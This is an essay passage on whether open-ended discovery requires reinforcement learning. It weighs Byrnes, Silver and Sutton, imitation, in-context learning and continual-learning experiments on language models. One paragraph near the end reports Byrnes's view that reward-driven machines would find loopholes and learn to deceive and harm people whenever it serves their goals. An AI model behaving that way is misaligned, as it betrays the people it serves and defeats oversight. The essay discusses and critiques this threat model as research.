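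These studies support the claim that people give their own ideas something like a value, and that this value affects which ideas they produce. They don't show that the value trains later thinking, because a brain region can respond to a good idea without making similar ideas more likely later. The experiments also used single words, which participants could judge immediately, while a research programme might seem promising for years before anybody knows whether it is.

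*Human preferences as RL critic values* acknowledges that there is no direct evidence on how the critic works in complex and abstract tasks, because most of the precise recordings come from animals making simple predictions. In one result it mentions that comes closer to curiosity, monkeys' dopamine neurons respond when the animals are about to learn how much water they will receive, even though knowing won't change the amount. If information can itself be rewarding, a researcher could get a reward from each thing she finds out along the way, but she still wouldn't know from those rewards which discoveries lead to a proof.

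### What the gambling task reveals about judgement

Studies of brain damage can test whether people need a valuation system to make good decisions. In the Iowa gambling task, which Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and colleagues introduced in 1994, players choose cards from four decks. Each card from two of the decks wins $100, but occasional large losses leave the player $250 worse off after ten cards. The other two decks pay $50 per card but have smaller losses, so ten cards leave the player $250 better off. Healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks, while patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tend to keep choosing the $100 decks.

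Healthy players also began to sweat slightly before choosing from a bad deck, but the patients did not. In 1997, Bechara and colleagues reported that the sweating began before healthy players could explain which decks were bad. Damasio interpreted this to mean that bodily reactions mark options as good or bad and guide decisions before people consciously work out which option is better. This is close to Byrnes's view, in which predictors trigger bodily reactions to a thought and help determine whether the brain keeps it.

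Maia and McClelland (2004) repeated the task but questioned players in much more detail. By the time players were choosing well, they could nearly always report which decks were better, and sometimes they knew this before their choices reflected it. The original questions had been too vague to detect what the players knew. Since conscious knowledge could explain the players' choices, the task doesn't show that unconscious feelings guide people to the right decks.

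This critique doesn't explain why the patients performed poorly. Fellows and Farah (2005) identified the order of the cards as a possible cause. The bad decks start with a run of wins, so every player first learns to like them and then has to learn to avoid them. When the researchers rearranged the cards so that losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage did as well as healthy people. Their main difficulty may have been abandoning a choice that used to work. Being able to do so matters in research too, because mathematicians have to give up methods that once looked promising. But the result is poor evidence for a general faculty of judgement in that region, and Holton's board-game study couldn't determine whether such patients judge positions worse than healthy people.

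### Whether the brain computes values at all

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex (or anywhere else in the brain)*, Hayden and Niv (2021) make a more basic objection, that the brain may not compute values at all. Many brain signals rise and fall with how much a person values something, but they could instead reflect attention, arousal or the action the person is preparing. The brain might also choose between two options by comparing them directly, without first giving each a number on a common scale. Reinforcement learning doesn't require values either, since policy-gradient methods can work without them.

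The objection therefore counts more against the critic than against RL. If Hayden and Niv are right, reward could still train people to have better ideas by directly changing which thoughts come to mind. But that would not be enough to support Byrnes, who claims that the brain contains a particular signal that keeps good thoughts and discards bad ones, and that the brain learns to predict this signal.

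One of Byrnes's readers asked whether valence might be like evolutionary fitness. A biologist can say that fitter animals leave more offspring, but no part of an animal measures its fitness. "Positive valence" might similarly be only a name for whichever thoughts win the competition for attention. Byrnes says that "we do things exactly when they're positive-valence" should seem almost a tautology. That works as a definition, but then the fact that people act on positive-valence thoughts is not evidence that the valence signal exists.

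If valence is a real signal, the claim can be tested, because changing the signal should affect thoughts regardless of their subject. Byrnes predicts that a shift towards negative valence would produce symptoms much like depression, and a shift towards positive valence symptoms much like mania. A stronger test would find the signal, lower it briefly, and check whether people or animals abandon whatever plan they are considering. The dopamine experiments come close to this for simple actions, since extra stimulation kept rats returning to a port after the sugar water was gone. But those rats learned over many trials, and nobody knows what they were thinking.

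### Whether people solve intellectual problems this way

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said that people may use RL for physical skills such as throwing a ball, but not for intellectual tasks such as solving problems. He mainly criticized a method that AI laboratories use, in which a program makes hundreds of attempts at a problem, checks the final answers, and reinforces every step of the successful attempts, including wrong turns. In his view, a person would instead look back over the work and decide which parts had helped.

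Karpathy is right that people don't learn mathematics by reinforcing every step that led to a success. Wiles succeeded once, after seven years, and reinforcing everything he did on the way would have reinforced his dead ends too. In Byrnes's model of human learning, each thought instead gets its own valence within moments, and the critic can lower its estimate of a method as soon as it fails. Looking back over a solution is also a series of thoughts, each of which could get its own valence. Recognising that a proof depended mainly on one lemma might make that kind of lemma more appealing next time.

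This answers the complaint about one algorithm but leaves open whether reward trains intellectual judgement at all. People might instead remember what worked, understand why, and reason about whether it will work again. Anne Collins's experiments show that memory and habit together can look much like learning from reward-prediction errors. Mathematical intuition could also come from memory and habit in this way.

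An experiment could help to separate these explanations. Suppose people learn two equally good methods for solving a type of puzzle, but the researchers secretly give one method easier puzzles at first, so it succeeds more often. The researchers then explain the trick. People who relied only on memory and reasoning should no longer prefer the favoured method. If reward had trained their judgement, the favoured method should still seem more promising to them, at least until further experience corrected this. To rule out habit, the researchers would have to have people use both methods equally often.

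## The argument that open-ended progress needs selection by results

Even if reward trains people's intellectual judgement, a machine might manage with something else. Byrnes thinks there are few alternatives, for reasons that depend very little on how the brain works. His argument in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* has four steps:

1. Random actions would practically never found a company or start a new science, so anything that does these things must have some way of finding the right actions.
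2. Only two ways work in practice. A system can do what skilled people would do, or it can want certain outcomes and search for actions that bring them about.
3. People, collectively and over time, went far beyond anything they could have copied. In 30,000 BC, nobody had any algebra or industry to imitate.
4. Goal-directed search must therefore explain how they did it, and a machine that did the same without help would need goal-directed search too.

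The first step is sound, since nearly all possible sequences of actions achieve nothing useful. But the argument works by elimination, so it depends on the list in step 2 being complete. Its conclusion also covers more than RL, because goal-directed search includes planning.

### The sealed box

Byrnes applies the argument to language models with a thought experiment. Millions of them spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box with a virtual world to explore. Would they invent new sciences and technologies, and then more that build on those? Humans have done something like this, but Byrnes thinks that language models as we know them never would.

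Part of Byrnes's reason, which he defends in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, is that a model can't properly understand a whole new field from notes if its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) stay fixed. If the box also contains software that keeps updating the weights, it needs a rule for choosing which of the models' new ideas to train on. Byrnes expects errors to compound if the rule is to keep whatever seems right. A model that trains on its own mistake becomes more confident in it, builds on it, and then trains on the consequences, so after enough rounds the models would get stupider. He concludes that the process needs a *ground truth*, a standard of success that doesn't depend on what the learner already believes, and that applying this standard amounts to pursuing an objective.

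Simple arithmetic supports his worry. Suppose a new result has a 99 per cent chance of being sound if everything it rests on is sound. The last result in a chain of 500 then has less than a 1 per cent chance of being sound. A check that catches nine errors out of ten raises this to about 60 per cent, but after 5,000 results it is below 1 per cent again. Checking each idea once, before accepting it, therefore only delays the problem. Over thousands of years, the learners also need to be able to find errors in what they have already accepted, like the one in Wiles's first proof.

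The box is a harsh test, since one person alone in it would fail and humanity needed tens of thousands of years and billions of lives to pass. Nobody can run the full experiment, so Byrnes's prediction about language models remains untested. The thought experiment is mainly useful because anyone who thinks a machine could pass has to explain where its corrections would come from.

### The case for reward

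Silver and Sutton, who build RL systems, make a bolder claim. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that we can understand intelligence and all its associated abilities as ways of maximising reward. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead thieves about the hiding places. The reward can be almost anything. An agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects must learn to recognise pebbles and find its way to beaches. To collect more, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and eventually build a corporation. The paper's main real example is AlphaZero, which learned Go from a reward given only at the end of each game, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and discovered new opening sequences.

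Silver and colleagues' claim that "reward is enough" doesn't literally mean that reward is necessary, but they also argue that the alternatives fall short. An agent can learn to predict what will happen without learning what to do. Imitation may be limited to what people already do, just as even a vast collection of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that only minimises surprise can't be directed towards an arbitrary goal, such as checkmate. They suggest that RL agents may be the only feasible solution in environments as complex as the natural world.

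They offer no guarantee about how quickly such agents would learn. This matters because an agent that learned only from pebbles might spend its entire existence picking them up by hand. They also use "reward" broadly enough to include reproductive success, so on their account evolution maximises reward too. A rival method that selected by results would therefore not refute them, even if it was a non-RL algorithm in the sense used here.

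Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, focus more on where reward should come from. They call an expert's rating of an AI's proposal before anyone has tried it "human prejudgement". A *grounded* reward measures what happened when the proposal was tried. For example, an expert can judge that a cake recipe looks promising, but a grounded reward could come from someone who ate the cake and reported whether it was tasty. An AI that learns only from prejudgement can't discover a better idea if the expert fails to appreciate it. Without grounding, it would become an "echo chamber" of existing knowledge. An AI trained on the beliefs of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the beliefs of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People needed experiments to move beyond each of these ways of thinking.

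This history is good evidence that progress needs a ground truth, but much weaker evidence that it needs reward. Physicists stopped treating Newton's mechanics as the final theory because some of its predictions were wrong, and they could have found that out without anyone being rewarded for it.

Silver and Sutton give the example of AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated about 100 million more by working with software that checks every step. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The software showed which proofs were correct, and RL used those results to improve the program. Silver and Sutton also want to extend grounded reward to vaguer goals. If a user asks to get fitter, a neural network could turn the request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep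 and steps. It could adjust that reward if the user is dissatisfied, but the user would still decide what is worth doing.

Both men have since founded companies based on these ideas. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised more than $1 billion in April 2026 and aims to reach superintelligence through experience and play, without imitating any human data, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Sutton, who founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, is more open to using human data. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says that prior knowledge and learning should be friends. He calls language models an amazing breakthrough that covers perhaps a quarter of intelligence, but objects that they stop learning once people start using them.

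Sutton and Javed base this on what they call the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, and the agent must keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. For the same reason, Sutton thinks it is a big mistake to rely on synthetic data, which is training material that programs generate. Javed asks who decides which synthetic data are good. This is the same selection problem as in the sealed box, but at present engineers solve it from outside, so a model can't get far beyond what human experts know how to check.

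When the interviewers asked how a machine would know when to change paradigm, Javed answered that it would have to find something better through its own experience, perhaps an approach that generalised better or made better predictions. That is selection by results, although a better prediction isn't a reward. Oak Lab's method for continual learning also selects units in a way that needn't involve reward. It keeps adding units with random connections to a neural network, and ordinary training then tests whether they are useful for whatever the network is learning. Sutton says the big question for any such system is what keeps its knowledge correct as it changes and stops it "drifting off into crazy land". He describes this as Oak Lab's greatest ambition, so he hasn't solved Byrnes's problem either.

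### Selection, results and reward

Three claims are easily confused here: that open-ended progress needs some kind of selection, that the selection must be based on results, and that it must be RL. They need different amounts of evidence.

It is close to a mathematical fact that a model that learns only from its own writing needs selection. If it trains on a fair sample of what it writes, it learns nothing on average, because it already predicts its own writing as well as possible. To improve, it must keep some outputs and discard others, or get information from somewhere else.

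Whether open-ended progress needs selection by results depends on what counts as a result. Mathematicians made progress for thousands of years without proof-checking software, by accepting arguments that seemed right to them. But they broke the arguments into small steps that other people could check, and they could compare different routes to the same answer. If two ways of counting the same set give different totals, at least one of them is wrong, whatever anybody thinks. Consistency isn't enough for claims about the physical world, since a false theory can be consistent. The argument for selection by results is convincing if it means that something other than the learner's current opinion must be able to show that an idea has failed, but this doesn't by itself imply that the learner wants anything.

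It doesn't follow that the selection has to be RL. At least three non-RL methods can keep good ideas and discard bad ones:

| Method | What it keeps | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checking | Proofs in which every step is valid | Which theorems are worth proving |
| Predictive accuracy | Models whose predictions come true | What to observe and predict |
| Planning towards a fixed objective | Plans with the best predicted results | Where the objective comes from, and which distant subgoals are promising |

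In practice, it is easy to use RL without calling it that. If a model trains on its own proofs, but only on those that pass the check, then passing acts as a reward of 1 and failing as a reward of 0, which is RL in the sense used here. So if the models in the sealed box updated their weights with their own successful ideas, the box would contain RL almost by definition. But they could avoid reward by storing the valid proofs in a library and searching it when they needed one, or by training on what they observed in the virtual world instead of on their own output.

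The harder problem is deciding which questions are worth pursuing. A proof checker accepts every correct sum, such as 2 + 2 = 4, so counting valid proofs would rank a list of a billion sums above Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Predictive accuracy has a similar weakness, because someone could spend a lifetime improving tide forecasts for one harbour without learning anything of wider use.

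Planning does better, since a planner can derive new questions from a fixed objective. The pebble collector has a good reason to study tides. But a planner also has to estimate which studies will help, often long before it can see how they connect to its objective. Before Frey's observation, someone who cared only about proving Fermat's Last Theorem would have had little reason to learn what Wiles knew about elliptic curves.

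A machine could start with judgement picked up from human writing, or with a programmer's rule, such as preferring short statements that have long resisted proof. After centuries in the box, however, the learners would be working in fields that no writer or programmer had imagined. They would need to notice which kinds of question had been productive and adjust their choices. If a learner estimates how productive a question will be and then corrects that estimate according to the result, the estimate is very nearly a value function. This is the strongest part of the case for RL, but it isn't conclusive, because a learner could instead keep a record of past projects and work out each time whether a new one resembled the successes.

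Byrnes doesn't think people do it that way. In his example, a mathematician, Bob, tries a proof strategy, fails, and becomes less likely to try it on similar problems. Byrnes takes this change to be RL and thinks Bob's success depends on countless repetitions of it. He doesn't think the brain's RL system is especially sophisticated, and he credits the cortex with most of what makes human intelligence special, but he thinks a system like the cortex could do almost nothing useful without RL. Memory and reasoning could again explain the change, though, and the sealed box can't show whether they or RL are at work in Bob's brain.

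### Replies to Byrnes

Several readers asked how Byrnes knows that imitation and goal-directed search are the only two options. He replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things, though he doesn't expect it to lead to superintelligence. He thinks that if there were another plausible approach, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is a reasonable bet, but a weak basis for ruling out other approaches. Sutton says that nobody anticipated how skilfully neural networks now use language, so a similar list from twenty years ago might well have left out imitation.

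One reader suggested that a model could think for a long time, write up its conclusions and train on them. Byrnes answered that it would also train on its mistakes, but added that people are presumably trying this already and that we will find out how far it gets. The reader also suggested building conventional software that calls on language models at many points. Byrnes objected that knowledge of any new field would then have to be kept in the models' notes, which is his argument about fixed weights again. Under either suggestion, the system still has to select which conclusions to keep, and the disagreement is over whether a model's own judgement is good enough to do that for centuries.

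Another reader pointed out that people learn from many observations that surprise them, which seems to involve neither imitation nor much pursuit of goals. Byrnes's own model of the brain includes this kind of learning in the cortex. What people observe also provides ground truth, because they can't decide in advance what they will see. But some surprises, such as lottery results, contain nothing worth learning, so a learner needs some way to choose where to look. Silver and colleagues' objection that knowing what will happen isn't enough to decide what to do also still applies.

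The same reader argued that values a learner already holds could guide what it learns. People interpret their experiences in light of what they care about. They set themselves subgoals that fit their values, get better at reaching them, and often notice when succeeding at a subgoal no longer gets them what they really wanted. A machine might similarly check each update against its existing character. Byrnes worries that if a ground truth keeps selecting the updates, their influence will eventually outweigh whatever values the machine started with. The reader proposed continuing to train the machine's character as well, so that the influence of those values never becomes negligible.

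This seems to me the most promising reply, because existing values can help a learner judge which problems matter, something proof checks and predictions don't determine. Values don't establish whether a solution works, but a learner with stable values, a good world model and a reliable check on its results could select by results for a long time without using reward to change what it wants. Nobody has shown that such values would remain useful in fields that didn't exist when the learner acquired them.

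Byrnes expects machines that could pass his test to deceive and harm people whenever it suits their goals. He argues that a search for whatever scores well tends to find loopholes, so "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". He thinks most people are different because of inborn social drives, and *Foom & Doom 2* describes writing a reward function with the same effect as an unsolved problem. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, is also wary of systems that learn entirely from their own experience, and told Transformer that we may have "dodged a bullet" by commercialising models trained on human text instead. The reader who defended existing values thinks continued character training would more likely than not keep these machines decent. Another reader argues that real decency works better than pretence under close scrutiny, as it does among friends. Byrnes replies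 that pretence is emotionally draining for people but not intellectually hard. His argument that the machines would deceive people is also weaker for a machine that selects ideas only by proof checks or predictive accuracy, because neither standard by itself gives the machine a goal that deception would serve.

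## Learning by imitation and prediction

Language models are the best evidence that a machine can become very capable without reward. During pretraining, a model only learns to predict text that people wrote, and it can then write essays, translate and program much as those people would. It is harder to say whether it could also discover things that nobody had written down, and then build on them.

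### How a prediction becomes an action

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to reduce the *loss*

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and the sum covers every position in the text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1 it adds 2.30, and at 0.99 only 0.01.

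A model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match how often people write each continuation. Suppose 70 per cent of people who write "at the end of my street, I turn" continue with "left" and 30 per cent with "right". A model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, while a more confident model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.76. The loss does not depend on where the roads lead. If most people write the same wrong answer to a question, the best predictor gives that answer the highest probability.

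A program makes the model write by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again. The predicted probability that a person would write "left" becomes the probability that the model writes it. If the model has access to a computer and the predicted text is a command to delete a file, the prediction can cause the file to be deleted.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes describes LLM pretraining as a "magical transmutation of observations into behavior" and argues that nothing like it happens in people. A listener can predict a speaker's next word, but predicting the sound doesn't produce the commands her mouth needs to say it, so she also needs a reason to copy him. On Byrnes's account, people imitate because they want to, consciously or not, and that desire ultimately comes from reward. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person she admires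 does it, or avoid it because a person she despises does it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text about both skateboarders in the same way.

The example shows that motives affect what people copy, but not that all human imitation needs a motive. People also pick up accents and phrases without noticing. Byrnes can explain this by unconscious motives, but that makes his account hard to test. In a discussion with another researcher, he imagined a module in Alice's brain that made her say whatever Bob would say in the same situation. He thought the module would hinder her learning, whereas being able to predict what Bob would say would help. The other researcher replied that people, like language models, learn a lot from examples without explicitly thinking about who produced them.

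### Whether an imitator can surpass its teachers

Imitators often do worse than their teachers because small mistakes add up. A learner who has only watched a good driver has never seen anyone recover from a skid. One mistake puts her in a situation that the lessons didn't cover, where she is more likely to make another.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss et al., 2024) describes a network trained to predict how Stockfish, a leading chess program, would evaluate moves. The network is a *transformer*, the design behind most language models. It played fast games against people at about grandmaster level without searching through future moves, but it didn't fully match Stockfish, which had used search to produce the training evaluations. Imitation can therefore replace a lot of planning at the moment of decision, provided that someone or something has already done the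 planning.

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on games between weak players and reported that it sometimes played better than any of them. It could do this because weak players make different mistakes. Suppose 40 per cent of them find the good move in some position, while the rest split evenly between six bad ones. A model that copies how often the players choose each move plays the good one 40 per cent of the time, while a model that always picks the most common move plays it every time. Researchers can also favour common moves without always choosing them, by lowering the *temperature*. At a temperature of one half, a program squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which raises the good move's probability from 40 to 73 per cent.

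This method works like a vote, so it fails when many players make the same mistake. If 45 per cent of players fall for a trap and 40 per cent avoid it, the most common move is wrong. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that their model needed varied training games to outplay the players it imitated. A vote can remove scattered errors from what a group already knows, but a majority vote among mathematicians would not have produced Wiles's 1994 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

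Imitation learners can also use recorded results to select which behaviour to copy. In *Decision Transformer* (2021), Chen, Lu and colleagues trained a transformer on recorded behaviour, with each step labelled with the total reward still to follow. The network learned to predict the next action from the situation and that total. When a user enters a high total, the network predicts what someone who went on to achieve it would have done. For example, a network trained on many people's drives to work could be asked for a 25-minute journey and would copy the choices that usually came before one. The training is still imitation, because the network learns to predict recorded actions and reward is only one of its inputs.

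This *return-conditioned* imitation can copy choices that succeeded only by luck. Suppose one option always pays £10, while another pays £100 one time in 50 and otherwise nothing. Every recorded £100 win came from the second option, so an imitator asked for £100 chooses it and wins £2 on average. A learner that stored each option's average value would choose the first option and get £10.

An imitator can also fail to combine the good parts of different records. Suppose one driver reaches the bridge in 5 minutes and then takes 50 minutes to get to the office, while another takes 30 minutes to reach the bridge and 20 from there. A temporal-difference learner can work out that the bridge is 20 minutes from the office and combine the two faster parts into a 25-minute trip. An imitator that has seen only the totals of 55 and 50 minutes has no 25-minute trip to copy, and it may not give a sensible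 answer if asked for one.

More recent work often uses a copy of the same model, given better information, as the teacher. In *self-distillation*, the teacher is given a worked example and the student isn't. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, had the student write its own answer and then adjusted its probabilities, token by token, towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own attempts, it can learn to recover from its mistakes.

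One experiment on self-distillation used medical questions that came with answers but no reasoning. The original model, which usually reasons at length before answering, got 31.2 per cent right. Ordinary imitation of the short answers made it reason less and lowered its score to 23.5 per cent. Self-distillation raised the score to 43.7 per cent, but still required people to supply the correct answers.

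### Imitating another learner

The people who wrote a model's training data kept learning throughout their lives, so a good enough imitator might learn to learn as they did. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that this won't work. He imagines a deep Q-network (a model-free program that learns the values of actions) learning to play the Atari game Breakout. Over a million training steps, the Q-network goes from random moves to skilled play, and a transformer learns to predict each move. Engineers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play.

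Byrnes accepts that the frozen transformer might play as well as the Q-network it imitates. He doesn't expect it to keep improving over the next 10 million moves until it plays much better than any example it was given, as the Q-network could by changing its weights after each batch of experience. The transformer would have to reproduce the effects of all those changes using only its temporary activity. In his view, the only practical way to find out what a large learning algorithm becomes after millions of updates is to run the updates, and a program that does so is no longer just imitating.

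An ideal imitator would not have this problem. *Solomonoff induction* is a theoretical prediction method that considers every possible computer program and gives shorter ones a higher initial probability, halving it for each extra bit. It then drops the programs that predict wrongly. The exact code of the Q-network, including its rule for updating weights, is one of the candidates, so Solomonoff induction would eventually find it and could then predict the Q-network's future learning. But no real computer can run this method. Training a transformer searches only the behaviours that a transformer can produce, and Byrnes thinks these don't include a different large network learning over millions of steps.

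Several of Byrnes's readers noted that this argument is more about transformers than about imitation. Information passes through a transformer's layers in order, so a model with 100 layers can make only about 100 successive updates per token. A network with enough changing memory could in principle do better, because its memory could serve the same function as the weights of the learner it imitates. Byrnes grants this but thinks engineers could never train such a network in practice. One reader tried a very small version by training a recurrent network to imitate a simple rule for choosing between slot machines. The training runs lasted 50 plays, but the network kept learning up to the hundredth. The experiment was informal and the rule requires storing only a few averages, so the result provides little evidence about Breakout.

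Laskin and colleagues (2022) had already tried to imitate learning with a method they called *algorithm distillation*. They recorded RL programs learning many related tasks, from clumsy first attempts to skilled play, and trained a transformer to predict the next action in these records. Later attempts are usually better than earlier ones, so the best prediction after a few poor attempts is a slightly better one. The transformer improved over successive attempts at new tasks of the same kind, even though its weights were frozen.

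Byrnes doubts that the imitator learned how to learn. If a man watches his friend spend an hour and 20 attempts finding the weak point of a video-game boss, he may beat the boss on his own second try. He has learned how to beat that boss, but not how to find other bosses' weak points. To test whether an imitator has learned how to learn, Byrnes suggests ending the recordings well before the teacher reaches its best performance and checking whether the imitator surpasses everything it saw. He found no imitator that did this in the studies he looked at.

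One reader replied by citing OmniRL, a newer system that trains on randomly generated decision problems and then adapts to standard tasks it has not seen, without changing its weights. This is harder to explain as memorised solutions. However, OmniRL handles only tasks with a limited set of distinct observations and actions, and it doesn't outperform a decent RL program trained for each task. The evidence so far suggests that a frozen network can imitate some short and simple kinds of learning, but doesn't yet show one continuing to make discoveries after its teacher stopped.

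### Long contexts and notes

A frozen model can also use its *context*, the text it can take into account while working, to keep track of what it finds out. Learning from this text without changing the weights is called *in-context learning*. Byrnes reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that longer contexts alone might provide enough continual learning for a datacentre full of models to work like a country of geniuses.

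Byrnes proposes testing this by training a language model on text that contains no linear algebra or anything that depends on it. Researchers would then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context and see whether it could answer difficult new questions and extend the subject. He predicts it would fail. Most sentences in such a textbook connect one unfamiliar concept to another. A reader needs to understand matrices before matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication before eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning). The model would have to rebuild this chain within its fixed number of layers for every token it wrote. A student could study the same books for weeks, and sentences that had meant nothing to her would start to make sense because her brain kept changing.

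A model can take more successive steps than it has layers if it writes notes, because each note carries the result of one pass through the layers to the start of the next. One of Byrnes's readers suggested that a model could learn to write explanations that suited its own way of reading, and to look for a better explanation when one didn't help. Byrnes answered that the notes would only repeat the kind of material already in the textbooks. He argued that if a model couldn't understand from the original books that a matrix represents a transformation, writing it out again wouldn't help.

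A similar problem would arise if a company hired people who had never heard of linear algebra to invent it in one-hour shifts. Each person would work only one shift, but could read their predecessors' notes and add to them. The first few shifts might go well, but once the notes took more than an hour to understand, each newcomer would spend the whole shift catching up.

The company could still make some progress after that. One person could rewrite the notes more clearly, and another could check a calculation without understanding the rest. Better explanations can help a great deal, since students today can learn in an afternoon what took mathematicians years to invent. The company's progress would depend on whether someone could keep condensing the growing subject into something a newcomer could use within an hour. A language model can read a textbook far faster than a person, but if Byrnes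 is right, more reading time wouldn't remove its equivalent of the one-hour limit.

Nobody had run the linear algebra test when Byrnes described it, and success on ordinary tasks can't replace it. A reader pointed out that ten years ago the same reasoning would have seemed to rule out a frozen model doing eight hours of programming in an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes replied that this doesn't have to involve learning for a system that has read billions of lines of code, as much as a person could read in 100 years without sleeping. If that is true, nobody can tell from a model's success whether it learned something new or recombined what it already knew. Withholding a whole subject from the model's training would make the difference much clearer.

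### Writing new knowledge into the weights

Byrnes's argument about frozen weights doesn't apply to a system that keeps updating its weights. But lasting change isn't enough to meet the standard in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, which requires a system to keep improving throughout its existence. Such a system has to keep its old abilities as well as gain new ones. Neural networks tend to lose old knowledge when they train on new material, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

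*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) describes a fast way to write a single document into a language model's weights. The method trains a second network to read a document and produce a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights for the language model. The language model can then answer questions about the document without having it in context. On a standard reading test, it achieved 82.5 per cent of the performance it had with the document in context. The update took less than a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for ordinary distillation, which has to generate questions and train on them.

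The second network was trained on passages of at most 256 tokens, yet it could almost perfectly store a four-digit number hidden in a text of 40,000 tokens. It handles long texts by making an adapter for each chunk and joining the adapters together. But the main experiments test one document or passage at a time, so they measure how well the method stores information, not how much a model could accumulate from a long series of documents.

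Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether a single model could accumulate skills over three rounds of training. It learned to answer science questions, use software tools and answer medical questions, one after another. With self-distillation, the model largely kept its earlier skills, whereas they deteriorated quickly with ordinary imitation of the same demonstrations. Self-distillation took about four times as long as ordinary imitation, and the researchers acknowledge that the model still loses some of its older abilities.

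They also taught a model about natural disasters that had happened after its original training. When they continued next-token training on the articles, the model gave fully correct answers to only 9 per cent of questions. It reached 80 per cent when trained to imitate question-and-answer pairs instead, and 89 per cent with self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, self-distillation reached 98 per cent and ordinary imitation 80 per cent. So predicting a text well doesn't guarantee that a model can use the facts in it.

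Self-distillation can also look like RL. Shenfeld and colleagues show that it is mathematically equivalent to maximising the reward

r = log p(answer | question, demonstration) − log p(answer | question)

If the demonstration raises the probability of an answer from 10 to 40 per cent, that answer gets a reward of log 4, or about 1.39, whether it is right or wrong. The formula measures agreement with a better-informed copy of the model, so it doesn't select answers by their results.

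Twenty rounds were much harder than three. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model 20 invented facts in succession, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts below −10 °C. They then asked it questions about the first 19. Some required the model to apply a fact or combine it with other knowledge, for example to work out that a Zorvathine container would melt if filled with liquid nitrogen.

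| How the model learned each fact | Questions about the first 19 facts answered correctly |
|---|---|
| The same statement, repeated in two formats | 1% |
| Self-distillation on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Self-distillation on answers the student wrote (two versions) | 27% and 31% |
| Imitation of 24 varied examples | 46% |

Self-distillation did worse here than ordinary imitation of varied examples, the reverse of Shenfeld's result. Model size may be part of the reason. Shenfeld and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than ordinary imitation in a model with 3 billion weights but better in models with 7 and 14 billion, because a small model is a poor teacher even when given the answer. O'Neill and colleagues ran their main comparison on a model with 4 billion weights.

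In a further experiment, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten more, varying the training for each part separately. The model could still answer about 46 per cent of questions about the original fact when the later facts came with varied examples, but about 8 per cent when they came as repeated statements. How it had learned the original fact made no clear difference. Models also kept some knowledge that they could no longer use to answer questions. When a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact, it typically still kept 69 per cent of the increase in the fact's probability that training had produced.

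Rehearsing old material helps models retain it, as it does for people. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a method that keeps each change to the weights small enough for rounding to restore the originally published model. In one test, a model learned six tasks in succession with regular rehearsal, and its performance on each stayed at or above 84.9 per cent of the level it had first reached. But its score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, fell by 13.7 points, 8.2 of them lost after the first task. In a test with 3,000 facts, a model that learned everything at once recalled 61.2 per cent, while one that learned in sequence with rehearsal recalled 31.0 per cent. Rehearsal also requires someone to keep the old material and decide how much of it to repeat, which becomes harder as the material grows.

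These figures measure how much a learner retains, and it could score perfectly without ever using that knowledge to learn something else. O'Neill's questions sometimes combined a new fact with general knowledge, but learning about the metal that melts in the cold was not a step towards a later discovery. In linear algebra, by contrast, someone who forgets what a matrix is can't understand an eigenvector. If each new idea depends on ten earlier ones, and the learner has an independent 46 per cent chance of being able to use each, it can use all ten about once in 2,400 attempts.

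A longer series of updates can also amplify a model's own mistakes. Shenfeld's students sometimes began answers with phrases like "Based on the text…" although they had no text, because their teachers had done so. Ignoring the first few tokens in training reduced this. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) reports a more serious case with a related method of self-distillation. A student produced a stray formatting pattern, the teacher (which was derived from the student) gave it some support, and the next update made it more common. This cycle continued until the model collapsed. It is a small example of what Byrnes expects in the sealed box. In the same study, training on mathematics raised mathematics scores but lowered scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, by 4 to 7 points. Even training on science lowered GPQA scores slightly.

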